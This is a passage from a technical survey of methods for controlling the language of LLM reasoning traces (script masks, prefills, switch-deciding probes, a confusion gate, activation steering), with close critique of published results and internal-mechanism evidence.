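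Chinese-only decoding beat unconstrained decoding, however, on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the model is better at these problems in Chinese but still tends to switch to English. Without a mask, the model scored 87.7% on the Chinese versions and 84.3% on the English ones. That fits their explanation, but the gap is only four problems.

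### When a mask helps

These results are consistent if the effect of a mask depends on how well the model reasons in the permitted script compared with the blocked ones, rather than on whether mixing languages is good for reasoning in general. For a Hindi puzzle, allowing only Latin script blocks a script in which the models are weak and leaves one in which they are strong. On Chinese MATH500 problems, the mask blocked English, in which QwQ-32B-Preview did slightly better (92.6% on the English versions). On the Gaokao problems, it blocked the weaker language.

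*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If the reasoning is held fixed, constraining an answer's format generally helps because the mask moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. Constraining the reasoning helps only if the traces the mask permits meet a suitable condition.

The size of the effect also depends on how much the mask has to block. A Han mask lowered the scores of Wang and colleagues' models by only about a point on Chinese puzzles, whereas QwQ-32B-Preview lost 5.6 points on MATH500. Li and colleagues found that one of those models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, switched languages on 21.2% of the Chinese MATH500 problems, compared with 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview. The puzzles also need less technical vocabulary than the MATH500 problems.

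The masks that improve accuracy most do not help a user who wants to read the trace. A Hindi speaker who cannot read English gets more correct answers with a mask that allows only Latin script, but cannot read the trace. The mask that keeps the trace in Devanagari reduced accuracy to 5%.

### What a script mask cannot block

English and French use the same letters, so a mask that permits one permits the other. In earlier tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned in English on nearly all requests for French, and a Latin mask would have blocked none of it. The French results from Wang and colleagues therefore compare Latin script with Chinese characters and do not show whether the models reason better in French or in English. A Latin mask also cannot separate Swahili or German from English, nor can a Cyrillic mask separate Russian from Ukrainian. Wang and colleagues found Persian in some traces on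 Arabic puzzles, and an Arabic mask would probably permit most of it.

Blocking English words instead of Latin letters is hard because languages share tokens. "Question", "table" and "important" are also French words, and many tokens are fragments, such as "tion", that occur in both languages. Wang and colleagues chose to block scripts because of this overlap, and suggest masks for individual languages as future work.

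A mask also cannot prevent transliteration, as Kwon and Park acknowledge. A model restricted to Devanagari can write "let me check" as लेट मी चेक, which is English in Hindi letters. Similarly, a model restricted to Latin script may reason about a Hindi puzzle in Hindi written with Latin letters, as many Hindi speakers do in text messages. Measuring the script of the trace would miss both cases.

Strict masks cause the opposite problem, because text in other scripts often needs some Latin letters. Zhang and colleagues cite product names, programming terms and code with Chinese comments, and conclude that restricting a model to one language does not work as a general rule. They instead train a classifier to decide when to mask, which the next section covers. In mathematics, even a trace written entirely in Thai needs x, sin and the commands that format a fraction. Exempting single letters solves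 part of this problem, but it also lets the model spell out English words one letter at a time.

### Masking compared with a prefill

Tam and colleagues tried masking but chose prefills instead, partly because they found only 1,410 tokens for writing Japanese and 4,225 for Chinese in Llama 3's vocabulary. A model limited to so few tokens has to build much of its text from short pieces, and it can't write terms and names in Latin letters as it normally would.

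They compared the two methods on MATH500 with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table shows the results for questions in the target language.

| Question and target language | Method | Traces in the target language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Prefill | 75.0% | 32.6% |
| Japanese | Mask | 63.6% | 42.0% |
| Chinese | Prefill | 73.8% | 73.6% |
| Chinese | Mask | 92.0% | 73.6% |

For Chinese, the mask produced many more traces in Chinese than the prefill did, with the same accuracy. For Japanese, it produced fewer Japanese traces than the prefill, probably because Japanese uses Chinese characters, so a Japanese mask has to permit many of the tokens that Chinese needs. With the mask, 18.4% of the traces on Japanese questions were in Chinese, and another 17.0% had no identified language.

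Tam and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the methods, which is true for Chinese but not for Japanese, where the gap is 9.4 points on 500 problems. That is about three standard errors, even without accounting for the fact that both methods were tested on the same problems. The mask produced only 3.6 points more Chinese traces than the prefill, too few to explain the gap. The opening word may be responsible, since the prefill made every trace start with まず ("first"), whereas the mask does not fix the opening word. If so, that word also caused some of the accuracy loss from Japanese prefills in the earlier tests.

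The two methods can also work together, with a prefill selecting the language and a mask then blocking other scripts. This would suit Thai, since about a fifth of the prefilled Thai traces in one earlier experiment came out in Chinese. It would help much less with French, because the mask would still permit English, or with Japanese, because it would still permit most Chinese text.

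## Letting a probe decide when to switch

A fixed mask treats every switch alike. Blocking English lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the Chinese MATH500 problems but raised it on the Gaokao ones, so some switches probably help the model and others hurt it. Li and colleagues sorted the switches into four patterns. Most often, the model inserts a short phrase that is more precise or takes fewer tokens. It also uses English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". In the fourth, it runs into difficulty and switches languages entirely, but often still fails to solve the problem.

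Li and colleagues designed their probe to tell helpful switches from harmful ones while the model writes.

### Labeling the switches

A probe learns from examples, so the researchers first needed switches whose effects they knew. They produced them as follows:

1. Let the model solve a problem freely under greedy decoding, and find each point where it switches between Chinese and English.
2. Go back to one such point, mask the new language for a single token, and let the model finish the trace.
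3. If there are too few natural switches, pick points where either language could plausibly have come next. Force a switch there by masking the current language for one token.
4. Compare the final answers with and without the switch. The switch is beneficial if the answer is right only with it, harmful if the answer is right only without it, and neutral otherwise.

The third step relies on a measure called language entropy. Wang and colleagues' entropy describes finished text, whereas this one describes the model's probabilities for the next token. Let p_en and p_zh be the total probabilities of English and Chinese tokens, and p′_en and p′_zh the same two numbers rescaled to add up to 1:

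H = (p_en + p_zh) × (−p′_en log₂ p′_en − p′_zh log₂ p′_zh)

If English has a probability of 30% and Chinese 60%, the second factor is 0.92 and H is 0.83. If each has 1% because the model is about to write a number, the second factor is 1 but H is 0.02. The first factor keeps H low at points where the model is unlikely to write a word in either language.

Most switches made no difference to the answer:

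| Problems | Labeled positions | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 11,986 | 10.5% | 80.3% | 9.2% |
| Gaokao Cloze | 2,670 | 14.3% | 75.7% | 10.0% |

These labels measure the effect of changing one token, and the token's language is only part of that change. Under greedy decoding, one different word can change the rest of the trace and its answer. If many labels came from such accidents, beneficial and harmful switches would be about equally common, and on MATH500 they nearly are. As with the fixed mask, a control that replaced words within the same language would show how much of the effect is due to language.

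### From activations to a decision

The probe takes activations from five of the model's layers, spread from the first to the last, and compresses them to 512 numbers using principal component analysis. Li and colleagues add three more features: whether the switch is natural or forced, its direction, and the language entropy. A small three-layer network uses these inputs to compute probabilities for the three labels. One such network is for blocking switches and another is for forcing them. Each has roughly half a million weights, compared with 32 billion in the model. Training adjusts only these two networks and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

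Li and colleagues replace each of the three training labels with a set of probabilities based on the length of the trace. If blocking a switch makes the trace much longer, they assign a higher probability to the switch being beneficial. The probe therefore learns partly to favor shorter traces, even though they evaluate it on correct answers.

While the model runs, the program checks two situations:

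- **The model is about to switch.** If the probe's probability of harm exceeds a threshold, the program masks the new language for that token.
- **The model is not about to switch, but language entropy is high.** If the probability of benefit exceeds another threshold, the program masks the current language and so forces a switch.

In all other cases, the model's own choice stands. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying a range of values on held-out problems.

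In one Chinese geometry trace, the model used the English word "notation" and then returned to Chinese. When it was about to write 表达式 ("expression") a little later, the program forced a switch and the model wrote "notation" again, which made the reference to the earlier term clearer. In another trace, the program replaced 优雅 with the English "elegant". Li and colleagues explain that calling a solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese. That may be true, but the probe outputs only probabilities, and its training data contain nothing about modesty.

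### Measured gains

Li and colleagues used 70% of the problems for training, 10% for choosing thresholds and 20% for testing. They repeated this with five random splits. They kept all positions from one problem in the same part, so the probe could not score well by recognizing a problem.

They report the change in accuracy and a score called decision utility. The probe scores +1 for blocking a harmful switch or forcing a beneficial one, −1 for blocking a beneficial switch or forcing a harmful one, and 0 if it leaves the model alone or the switch is neutral. Decision utility is the average of these scores over all test positions.

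| Trained on | Tested on | Utility | Accuracy gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | MATH500 | 0.0056 ± 0.0029 | 1.62 ± 1.01 |
| Gaokao Cloze | Gaokao Cloze | 0.00014 ± 0.0040 | 2.92 ± 2.12 |
| MATH500 | Gaokao Cloze | −0.0004 | 2.12 |
| Gaokao Cloze | MATH500 | 0.0024 | 3.00 |
| MATH500 | AIME 2024 | 0.0036 | 0.00 |
| Gaokao Cloze | AIME 2024 | 0.0054 | 3.33 |
| Both | AIME 2024 | 0.0033 | 3.00 |

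The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five splits. A fifth of MATH500 is 100 problems, so the gain is less than two problems per split. A fifth of Gaokao Cloze is about 24 problems, each worth about 4.2 points, so the gain of 2.92 is less than one problem per split. Both average gains are more than three standard errors above zero if the splits are treated as independent, but all five draw on the same problems, so the real uncertainty is larger.

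On AIME 2024, the probe trained on Gaokao problems raised the score from 11 to 12 out of 30, and the one trained on MATH500 did not change it. The combined probe's figure of 3.00 is odd because it does not correspond to a whole number of problems.

Giving the model the English versions of the problems would have helped more than the probe on AIME, where it solved 16 of 30 in English. On MATH500 it scored 2.0 points higher in English, slightly more than the probe's gain. Someone who wants only correct answers and has a good translation may therefore not need a probe, except on the Gaokao problems.

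### Why the projected gain was too high

The highest utility that Li and colleagues obtained was 0.0107, or about one net useful decision per 93 positions. A Chinese prompt leads to about eight switches, so they infer that one question in 12 (93/8) should benefit, for a potential gain of 8.3 points. The measured gain on MATH500 was about a fifth of that.

Part of the gap comes from using the highest utility instead of the average. With the MATH500 average of 0.0056, the same calculation gives about 4.5 points. The projection also implies that few of the model's mistakes are unrelated to language. The model already solves 90.6% of the Chinese problems, so gaining 8.3 points would mean correcting almost nine in ten of its mistakes.

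Multiplying by eight is also wrong if several switches in a trace affect the same answer. If blocking any one of three switches would correct a wrong answer, the probe can score three points of utility for one solved problem. Each label also describes a single change to a trace that otherwise runs freely. The first intervention changes the text that follows, so later switches may not have the effects the probe learned to predict.

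For the probe trained and tested on Gaokao problems, utility was close to zero, at about one net useful decision per 7,000 positions. It must have been negative in at least one split, since the standard deviation was almost 30 times the average. The most likely reason is a lack of data. The training positions came from only about 83 problems, and positions from the same problem are far from independent. The thresholds depended on about 12 problems, which contained 59 positions where switching affected the answer.

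The 2.92-point rise in accuracy on those problems is harder to explain. The probe trained on MATH500 had slightly negative utility on Gaokao problems, yet accuracy rose by 2.12 points. On AIME, the same probe had positive utility, but accuracy did not rise. Either utility is a poor guide to accuracy or much of the measured gain is noise. Li and colleagues could test whether the probe's predictions caused the gains by blocking and forcing switches at random, as often as the probe does. If accuracy rose by a similar amount, the predictions would not be the cause.

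### Correct answers or a chosen language

This probe is designed to increase correct answers and has no target language. On Gaokao Cloze, 66.8% of its interventions promoted English, although the model does better on these problems in Chinese. Li and colleagues cite this as evidence that the probe does more than pick the stronger language. For a student who wants to read the trace in Chinese, the interventions often make it worse. A single English "notation" may not matter to that student, but a switch to three pages of English would also be labeled beneficial if it led to the right answer.

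*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows in a different experiment that accuracy and answering in the requested language can conflict. It kept mathematics problems in their original language but replaced the worked examples and the cue for the answer with English or Chinese versions. Accuracy rose, but the answers followed the new language, so fewer were both correct and in the requested language. At least one model, GLM-Z1, avoided this conflict when given English examples and an explicit request to answer in the target language. It scored 74.6% and kept to that language in 97.0% of answers, compared with 70.8% and 94.5% when everything was in the original language. These results concern answers, and requests work less well for traces.

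To make a probe serve readability, its designers would have to change what counts as a good switch. One way is to score each version of a trace like this:

score = c − λu

The score is c − λu, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, u is the share of the trace outside the target language, and λ is the weight the reader gives to avoiding foreign text. A switch is worth allowing if it raises the expected score. With λ = 0, this rule reproduces the labels based on correct answers alone. With a very large λ, it amounts to a fixed mask. If λ is 0.5, an English term that adds 1% of foreign text lowers the score by 0.005, so it is worth allowing if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than half a percentage point. Moving 80% of the trace into English lowers the score by 0.4, so it would have to raise that chance by more than 40 percentage points.

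The share of foreign text is a crude measure of readability, which also depends on the reader. Ratings from the intended readers would be better but cost more to collect. The simplest change, which needs no new training, would be for the program to stop forcing switches out of the target language and block natural ones unless the predicted benefit is high. The published results don't show how much accuracy this would preserve.

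*Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) adjusts the scores of tokens associated with a chosen language, without training a network. An adaptive version varies the adjustment with the model's confidence in that language. The method reduced unwanted language mixing in summaries without lowering their quality. It is still unclear whether it would keep a long reasoning trace in Thai.

### The Language Confusion Gate

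Zhang and colleagues also built a small network, but they use theirs to keep stray foreign words out of a model's text. Their Language Confusion Gate reads the activations of the last layer and predicts which of the four token families from their tagging scheme may come next. It has two layers and fewer than a million weights. Training it doesn't require checking any answers, whereas Li and colleagues' probe learns from the final answers.

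The training labels come from the model itself, a method called self-distillation. The model's own probabilities need a correction first, because they favor widely used scripts. To compute a logit, the model compares its last activation, h, with a list of numbers for each token, the token's output embedding, e_i:

logit of token i = ‖h‖ × ‖e_i‖ × cos(angle between h and e_i)

The symbol ‖e_i‖ is the length, or norm, of the token's embedding. A token with a long embedding can get a high logit even if the embedding's direction fits the context less well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the 5% with the longest embeddings, compared with 0.14% of tokens in the "all other scripts" family.

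Dividing each logit by ‖e_i‖ removes this advantage. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was translating a sentence into Hebrew, and the most probable next token was a Chinese word for "more", at 26.2%, ahead of a Hebrew token at 20.4%. After the correction, the Hebrew token rose to 43.8%, and no Chinese token remained in the top ten.

To train the gate, the researchers ran the model on about 78,000 texts in over 200 languages. At each step, they marked a family as allowed if any of its tokens were among the most probable after the correction. The gate learned to predict these marks, and the model's weights did not change. The correction cannot help with confusion between English and Chinese, because both have many long embeddings.

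The gate intervenes only when sampling could pick a token from a family that it forbids. Three rules limit it further:

- It never masks symbols or the "all other scripts" family.
- It always allows the family of the last word written.
- It does nothing if the model's leading candidates include no token from the families it predicts.

The probe-based method intervenes at fewer than 0.4% of tokens in Zhang and colleagues' test data. It adds about 0.4% overhead to each step, and Alibaba uses it in its production system for Qwen.

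Most of the published results are about answers, because the models ran without reasoning. On translations that should contain no Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with at least one fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. The share with a Chinese or Japanese character fell from 4.5% to 0.1%. Translation quality did not change. Instructing the model to avoid mixing languages reduced the 4.5% only to 4.2%, and so did greedy decoding.

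Zhang and colleagues also tested reasoning models on Python problems written in Arabic and Hebrew, with ten attempts per problem. The table shows the share of responses containing at least one Chinese or Japanese character and the share of attempts that solved the problem.

| Model | Responses with such characters, no gate | With gate | Problems solved, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
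| Qwen3-8B | 1.50% | 0.06% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.12% | 0.00% | 80.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.38% | 0.06% | 59.9% | 60.2% |

The percentages fit a total of 1,600 responses per model. That would mean a fall from 24 responses to one for Qwen3-8B, from two to none for Qwen3-30B, and from six to one for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model. Only the first fall is large enough to be convincing. The results do not separate traces from answers. The researchers also counted only Chinese and Japanese characters in this test, so they would have missed a trace written wholly in English.

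The gate would not prevent such a trace either. If the model opens its reasoning about an Arabic problem with "Okay", the gate allows Latin letters for the next word because the previous word used them. The gate was also trained on the model's preferences, which may well favor English in a reasoning trace. A user could combine the gate with an Arabic prefill, but no experiment here tests this.

Even in answers, the gate blocks some foreign words that belong there. Human annotators picked out English terms that Qwen3-8B had used naturally in its translations, and the gate allowed 86.7% of them. On texts whose reference translations sometimes contain Latin letters, the gate cut the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with such letters from 46.3% to 25.9%. That is about a third lower than the 38.4% in the references, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as not much lower. Blocking these words could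 be a serious problem in a technical trace full of English terms.

### Beyond Chinese and English mathematics

Li and colleagues tested their probe only on mathematics problems, with one model and one pair of languages. They chose QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from late 2024, because it mixes languages unusually often. A probe has fewer chances to help a model that rarely switches. Like a script mask, the program could not distinguish French from English.

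Research on other languages gives mixed support for the idea that some switches are useful. Lin and Jurgens found no significant link between the density of switches and accuracy in traces from 17 models. In a second dataset, of over 80,000 responses from three models and their fine-tuned versions, dense switching was associated with wrong answers. Switches to words with the right meaning were associated with correct answers in both datasets. *x1* (2026) compares a model trained to adapt its reasoning language with the original model. On multilingual AIME problems, responses with more mixing than the original's had a net benefit of 0.85%, against 0.11% for those with less. On school arithmetic, the figures were closer, at 0.26% and 0.21%. These are all correlations, so they do not establish that forcing or blocking a switch in Hindi would change the answer.

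Building a probe for another language pair would take considerable work, because the labels for MATH500 alone required the model to finish about 12,000 altered traces. The probe is also trained on one model's activations, so a developer who moves to a new model would normally have to collect new labels and retrain the probe.

Running a probe requires access to the activations and control over each token as the model produces it. Developers have both with an open model, but usually have neither when they use a closed model through an API. The provider could run a probe for its customers, as Alibaba does with its gate.

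## What stays the same inside the model

Requests, prefills, masks and probes can all change the language of a trace without changing the model's weights. Calling the model "the same" could mean several things, and fixed weights do not guarantee all of them.

### The argument from fixed weights

Without an intervention, the model gives a candidate token v the probability p_θ(v | q, y), where q is the prompt and y is the trace so far. The four methods change this as follows:

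- **Request:** p_θ(v | q′, y), where q′ is the prompt with the request added.
- **Prefill:** p_θ(v | q, y′), where y′ begins with the supplied words.
- **Mask:** p_θ(v | q, y) / Z for permitted tokens and zero for the rest, where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens.
- **Probe:** the original probability at most steps, and the masked one wherever the program blocks or forces a switch.

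The function p_θ is the same in every case. Requests and prefills give it a different context, while masks and probes change which token the program draws from its output. Once the developer removes the intervention, the original context gives the original probabilities again.

The effect therefore ends when the intervention does, unless something else carries over. If a chat product saved a user's request and added it to later conversations, the effect would continue, but only because the request would still be in the context.

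Another claim is that the model keeps its preference for a hub language. This also follows if "preference" means the language the model uses when nobody specifies one. But the word could also mean that the model's internal computation leans towards English even while it writes a Hindi trace, and only measurements of the hidden activations can test that.

The claim that these methods add no competence in the target language also needs evidence. Because the weights are fixed, a Swahili prefill cannot improve the way the model continues Swahili text. But this does not establish how well the model could already do so, or that the context cannot help. For example, a prompt with a glossary of Swahili mathematical terms might let the model solve problems it would otherwise miss.

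A prefill of a few words contains no such help. The earlier results suggest that it mostly brings out an ability the model already has, as with the long French traces in Qi and colleagues' tests.

### What a logit lens shows

The simplest way to look for a language preference inside a model is the logit lens. Normally, the model multiplies only the last layer's activations by a matrix U to get the logits. The activations have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply U early:

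p_j = softmax(U h_j)

Here h_j is the activation after layer j, and p_j is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the lens to Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. In one example, the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese. Its last layer correctly gave 花, but the middle layers gave "flower". In the largest model, with 80 layers, the lens showed almost nothing recognizable up to about layer 40. From there to layer 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, which overtook it only in the last ten layers.

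Wang and colleagues did the same with reasoning models on their logic puzzles, recording the script of the most probable token at each layer. On Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the hidden layers of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Devanagari appeared only in the final ones. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in both the hidden layers and the written trace. The table shows the correlation between the two shares across difficulty levels, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

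| Puzzle language | Script | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.741 | 0.996 | 0.899 |
| Arabic | Latin | 0.717 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.884 |
| Hindi | Latin | 0.888 | 0.917 | 0.897 |

These correlations are limited evidence. The puzzles have only seven levels of difficulty, and with seven points a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The two lowest Arabic figures don't. Also, any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

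The tokenizer may also distort the result for the largest model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's split Devanagari into byte-level pieces, which makes the lens's output hard to read. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is built on Llama 3.3, so a count of whole Devanagari tokens could miss some of the Hindi in its middle layers.

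More basically, the lens detects only the part of an activation that lines up with token vectors. Wendler and colleagues measured this alignment on a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%. In the largest Llama-2 model, activations scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end. The rest of the activation can carry information about the context or the target language that the lens misses.

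Wendler and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because English dominated the training text. The lens also cannot show whether later layers use that closeness. The same caution applies to Jinnai's use of a lens on a model trained to reason in Japanese, which the next section covers.

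### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching gives better evidence about causes. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used pairs of translation prompts with the same content. The model did well on one prompt in each pair and badly on the other. In six of the pairs, the successful prompt was for a translation into English and the other was for a translation into a different language. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the run on the other prompt, one layer at a time.

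In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, copying an activation had little effect before layer 15. The output switched to English between layers 15 and 16. Copying raised the output's score for overlap with the correct English translation by 8.0 points over the unmodified run at layer 15, and by 28.5 points at layer 16. An activation from a different sentence gave almost the same gains, 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the activation supplied the language at that depth, not the meaning of the sentence.

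The content became transferable one layer later. On a reading-comprehension test, copying the activation from a successful run on the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With an activation from a different question, accuracy levelled off at about 26%, close to guessing. Languages other than English became transferable only around layer 24. Two other models, from Alibaba and Meta, went through these stages in the same order but at different layers.

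English therefore seems to act as an early default that later layers can override. But all three were pretrained models translating sentences or answering short questions, so the layers may work differently when a model is thousands of tokens into a reasoning trace.

Gurgurov and colleagues studied script rather than language, using Hindi and Arabic text in both native and Latin letters. They patched attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the activations of five late heads from a run in Devanagari into a run in Latin letters was enough to change the script. Patching only the first token switched 36% of outputs, and continuing to patch switched all of them.

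They found no such small group of heads for Latin script. Many heads each contributed a little, and the strongest effects were several times weaker than those of the Devanagari heads. This fits the idea that the model has a specific mechanism for switching out of Latin script but needs none to stay in it. It may also explain why Devanagari appears so late under the lens.

Neither study involved a forced reasoning trace. Liu and colleagues come closest. They used prefills to keep the traces of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models in the language of the question, for 11 languages, and tracked the rank of the correct answer through the layers with a logit lens. The answer was a number, so it was the same in every language, and its rank changed similarly across layers in all of them.

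The activations for German, Russian and Chinese were highly similar to those for the English version of the same problem. The similarity was lower for Japanese and Telugu, and weak for Swahili. German activations were nearly as similar to English when the model got the problem wrong as when it got it right, so shared correct answers do not explain the resemblance.

A model that writes German because of a prefill still seems to do much of the same computation as it does in English. The evidence for an English preference is weakest for Swahili, one of the languages in which forcing the model to reason reduces accuracy the most. Determining how much the prefill itself shifted the activations would also require the same measurements on traces that had no prefill.

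### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes the model's computation while it runs. The developer adds a vector to the hidden activations to push the output towards a chosen language. This alters the computation more directly than changing the context or masking tokens does, but it still leaves the weights unchanged.

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, compute the vectors as follows:

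1. Run the model on translations of the same sentences in many languages.
2. At each layer, average the activations over all the text in one language.
3. Average these results over all languages, to estimate what the sentences have in common.
4. Subtract the common part from each language's average. What remains is the vector r for that language.

If the question and answer should be in the same language, the steered activation is:

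h′ = h + α × r / ‖r‖

Here α sets the strength. To get a German answer to a French question, the program replaces r with the German vector minus the French one. Sterz and colleagues found that this reduced answers in the wrong language while largely preserving accuracy, which an earlier steering method had not done.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether such effects come from the direction of the vector or from any disturbance to the model. Steering a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from English to Chinese at one layer made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same size. Across seven models, steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it, as expected if English is the default. Strong steering in the late layers often led to repetitive or broken text.

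Steering a model toward a language can work better than asking for that language in the prompt. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares the two methods on open-ended questions in 32 languages. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the answer is both relevant and in the requested language. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Requested language | Request written in English | Request written in that language | Best steering method |
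|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.4 | 76.6 | 97.6 |
| French | 66.8 | 66.6 | 96.4 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 79.6 | 49.8 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 67.9 | 32.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 64.5 | 15.6 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 38.2 | 8.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 84.5 |

The model wrote good Swahili when asked, so its low steering score for Swahili is due to a poor steering vector, not a lack of ability. No method worked well for Tibetan. Requests for English scored only 7.1 on the benchmark, which is suspicious because English should be the easiest language for this model. Leaving English out raises the average for requests by about 2 points but does not change the overall result.

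These results don't show that steering can keep a long trace in one language, because Srivastav stopped each output after 40 tokens and a trace can run to thousands. Small distortions could add up over that length, and a vector strong enough to prevent language drift might also damage the reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest steering as future work for reasoning models.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can have the same effect as changing them. Many layers include a bias, which is a fixed list of numbers learned in training that the layer adds to its output. Adding the same steering vector for every token is equivalent to adding that vector to a bias. A developer could instead change the weights by saving the new bias in the model's file, and everyone who downloaded the file would get the steered behavior.

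### When the wrapper is always on

If a provider starts every trace with a French prefill and users can't turn it off, they have no practical reason to care that the weights are unchanged. No test through that interface could distinguish this system from a model retrained to produce the same outputs with the same probabilities. Alibaba's Language Confusion Gate already works this way for stray foreign words.

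The objection is right about that user, but the difference matters to others. Someone who downloads the weights gets the original model without the prefill, and its traces go back to English. The same happens if the provider uses the model in a second product and forgets to add the prefill. Safety tests run with the prefill would not cover either case.

A developer who later trains the model without the wrapper starts from the original model, with its original habits. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can push a model out of the user's language, as it did with Llama-3.2-3B in Ukrainian. If the developer instead fine-tunes the model on French traces collected through the wrapper, the habit of reasoning in French is stored in the weights and no longer depends on the prefill.

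### Context as a temporary weight change

A more technical objection is that a prompt already works like a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a version of this for a transformer block, the unit that makes up each layer of a language model. In a block, an attention step combines information from the context, and a small network then processes the result, first multiplying it by a weight matrix W.

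Let a be the attention output for a token without some part of the context, such as a request for French, and let a + δ be the output with it. The network then computes W(a + δ). The block would give the same result without the request if its weights were W + ΔW, where:

ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because ΔW multiplied by a equals Wδ, which is just what the missing request would have added.

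Suppose, for example, that W is the single number 2, and the attention output for one token is 3 without the request and 4 with it. With the request, the network computes 2 × 4 = 8. To get 8 from an input of 3, the weight would have to be 8/3, or about 2.67. If the outputs for the next token are 5 and 7, the network computes 2 × 7 = 14, and getting 14 from 5 takes a weight of 2.8. The two tokens need different weights, so no single new value of W can replace the request.

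A ten-layer model trained on simple regression problems gave the same outputs with the context as with the substitute weights, to within about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models.

The result is consistent with the claim that the effect ends with the intervention. The computer never calculates or stores ΔW, and anything equivalent to it disappears when the request ends. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit for this reason, and they note that in general no fixed update can reproduce a context exactly.

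The objection is stronger against the claim about competence. In the regression experiments, adding examples to the context changed the model's predictions much as fine-tuning on them did. A prompt full of worked problems in Swahili might therefore improve Swahili reasoning while it stays in the context. This gain would be temporary and would come from the information in the prompt. A one-sentence request or a short prefill does not supply that information.

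Making a prompt's effect permanent requires changing the model's weights, and this can lose some of the effect. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) recorded how an instruction changed the activations of Gemma 3 1B over a set of examples. They then calculated the fixed weight change that came closest to reproducing those changes, added it to the model and removed the instruction.

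| Task | Original model with instruction | Edited model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The edited model would fail the removal test described earlier, since it behaves differently with no instruction in the context. A developer could try the same method with a request to reason in Thai, but this would change the model, and the request may not transfer well. When Mazzawi and colleagues used the method to add new facts, the edited model did much worse on questions phrased differently from the ones used to calculate the edit.

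### What a forced trace tells an overseer

Even if the internal computation still leans towards English, a forced Thai trace can affect the answer, because the model computes its answer from the trace as written. Experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by having R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer school arithmetic questions in one language using its prefilled traces for the same questions in another. The model answered only 40% of the Chinese questions correctly with Telugu traces, but 87% of the Telugu questions with Chinese traces. The answers clearly depended on the traces, and the Telugu traces contained worse reasoning.

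The language of the trace mattered as well as its content. When the researchers translated the Swahili and Telugu traces into English before inserting them, accuracy usually went up. The model seems to use English text better even when the meaning is the same, which is further evidence of a preference for English.

A forced Telugu trace therefore helps produce the answer in that run, but it may be a poor guide to how the model solves the same problem for other users or without the prefill. Someone checking a model for dangerous plans would want to examine its unforced traces too, translated if necessary.

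In another test, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and counted how often the model gave the wrong number as its answer. The table shows the results for some models and languages.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
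| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models depend more on their traces in languages other than English. Their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B support this, since it copied the wrong number in 12% of English cases and in 40% to 61% of cases in the other ten languages. But the conclusion does not hold for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose rate in English is in the middle of the range across languages, or for the 70-billion-parameter model in Chinese.

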